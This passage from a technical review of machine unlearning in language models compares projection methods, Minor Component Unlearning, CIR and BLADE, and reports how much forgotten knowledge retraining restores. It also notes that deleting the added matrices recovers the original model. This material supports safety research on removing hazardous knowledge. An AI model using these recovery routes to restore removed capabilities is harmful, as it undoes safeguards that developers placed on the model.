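Projecting out the second axis turns $h = (3, 2)$ into $(3, 0)$. Later layers can't recover the 2 from this, and projecting again changes nothing. The method is well suited to repeated unlearning because later projections don't bring back what earlier ones removed.

To test relearning, Wu and colleagues made Llama 2 7B unlearn school questions about genes and traits, then trained it for five epochs on neighbouring biology topics. Accuracy on the forgotten questions was then 38.3 percent with the projection method and at least 50.6 percent with the other methods. The lower score favours the projection, but the test doesn't show whether a model that had never learned the material would also have scored 38.3 percent.

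The word "irreversible" applies to the activations, not the weights. The method trains only the inserted matrices, so the original weights still contain everything they did before. Someone with the weights could delete the matrices and get the old model back. The knowledge is therefore disconnected, even if the model resists ordinary retraining well.

### Changing the less important directions

Xiao and colleagues' theory predicts that retraining first reverses changes along the directions in which activations vary most. Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), therefore removes the average activation and the main directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. They tested it with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which pushes each MLP's output away from its original direction. They also combined it with CIR, an earlier technique that removes the main directions from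 the training gradients.

The table gives Xiao and colleagues' results for the computer-security questions, where the original model scored 57.6 percent. They retrained on four fifths of the forgotten facts and tested on the rest. The last column corrects for guessing.

| Method | General exam (originally 65.1%) | After unlearning | After retraining | Share of original knowledge regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
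| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 91% |
| RMU and MCU | 49.3% | 28.8% | 53.9% | 89% |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% | 94% |
| MLP Breaking and MCU | 60.4% | 26.0% | 52.0% | 83% |
| MLP Breaking and CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% | 37% |
| MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% | 20% |

Adding MCU to RMU barely changed how much knowledge the model lost, and retraining restored nearly all of it in both cases. Adding CIR to MLP Breaking and MCU made a much larger difference. After unlearning, the model scored 26.0 percent without CIR and 25.9 percent with it, but after retraining it scored 52.0 percent without CIR and 31.6 percent with it.

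The last row is one of the most promising results for removal. The model kept its general ability, so collapse doesn't explain why it regained so little. Its final score is close to the 31.2 percent that Deeb and Roger's model reached on invented birth years it had never seen, although the two tests are too different for a direct comparison.

But the test can miss facts that are each hidden in a different way. MCU and CIR may well hide facts like this, because they are designed to avoid the directions that many texts share. Retraining directly on the left-out facts, alongside a model that never had them, would test this.

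More retraining could matter too. If retraining reverses 10 percent of a change, the formula in their theory predicts that 20 times as many steps would reverse 88 percent. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that such changes never fully reverse, because the gradients from different texts cancel out along these directions. Only longer retraining runs can show which prediction holds.

### When forgetting goes past ignorance

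*BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) uses two nested training loops. The inner loop takes several steps to repair performance on the retain set, and the outer loop then takes one small step towards forgetting. That step makes the model's predictions on the forget set more uncertain, but stops changing a prediction once it is uncertain enough. This bilevel design was more stable than the strongest competing method when the forget set became four times as large and when the model unlearned four sets in a row.

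On TOFU, a dataset about invented authors, BLADE can be compared with a model that was never trained on the authors to be forgotten. The overall score is higher when a model remains generally useful, gives the forgotten answers a low probability and shares little of their wording. When the task was to forget 1 percent of the dataset, BLADE scored at least 0.800 and the comparison model scored 0.655. The comparison model still gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.166, and its guesses shared much of their wording, as expected of guesses written in ordinary sentences.

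A higher score can therefore mean that a model behaves less like one that never knew the facts. None of the three parts of this score measures relearning either. Like the projection method, BLADE freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. A developer can switch the additions off and return to the original model, which Toufikuzzaman and colleagues count as an advantage, but this also means the original weights still contain the knowledge.

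### Starting again with a fresh model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. A student that starts from random weights can learn only what the teacher's outputs contain. If some knowledge no longer appears in those outputs, the student might lack it even if the teacher still has it.

If a student model already had the knowledge before distillation, it can keep internal traces of it even when its outputs no longer reveal it. Rupa and Andy used a student that had already memorised nine secrets and a teacher that had never memorised any. After distillation, the student gave the secrets a probability of at most about 0.00003 on the measure they report, and it predicted other text as well as before. Yet a probe could still separate the prompts for memorised secrets from similar prompts with 92.2 percent accuracy in the student, compared with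 66.1 percent in the teacher.

Evidence for distillation into a new model is still limited. O'Brien and colleagues describe a proof of concept by Bruce W. Lee and colleagues (2025) that combined distillation with filtered data and made the suppression robust. Lee and colleagues tested models with up to 500 million parameters and used at most 500 steps of adversarial fine-tuning, a twentieth of the steps that O'Brien and colleagues used on their own filtered models.
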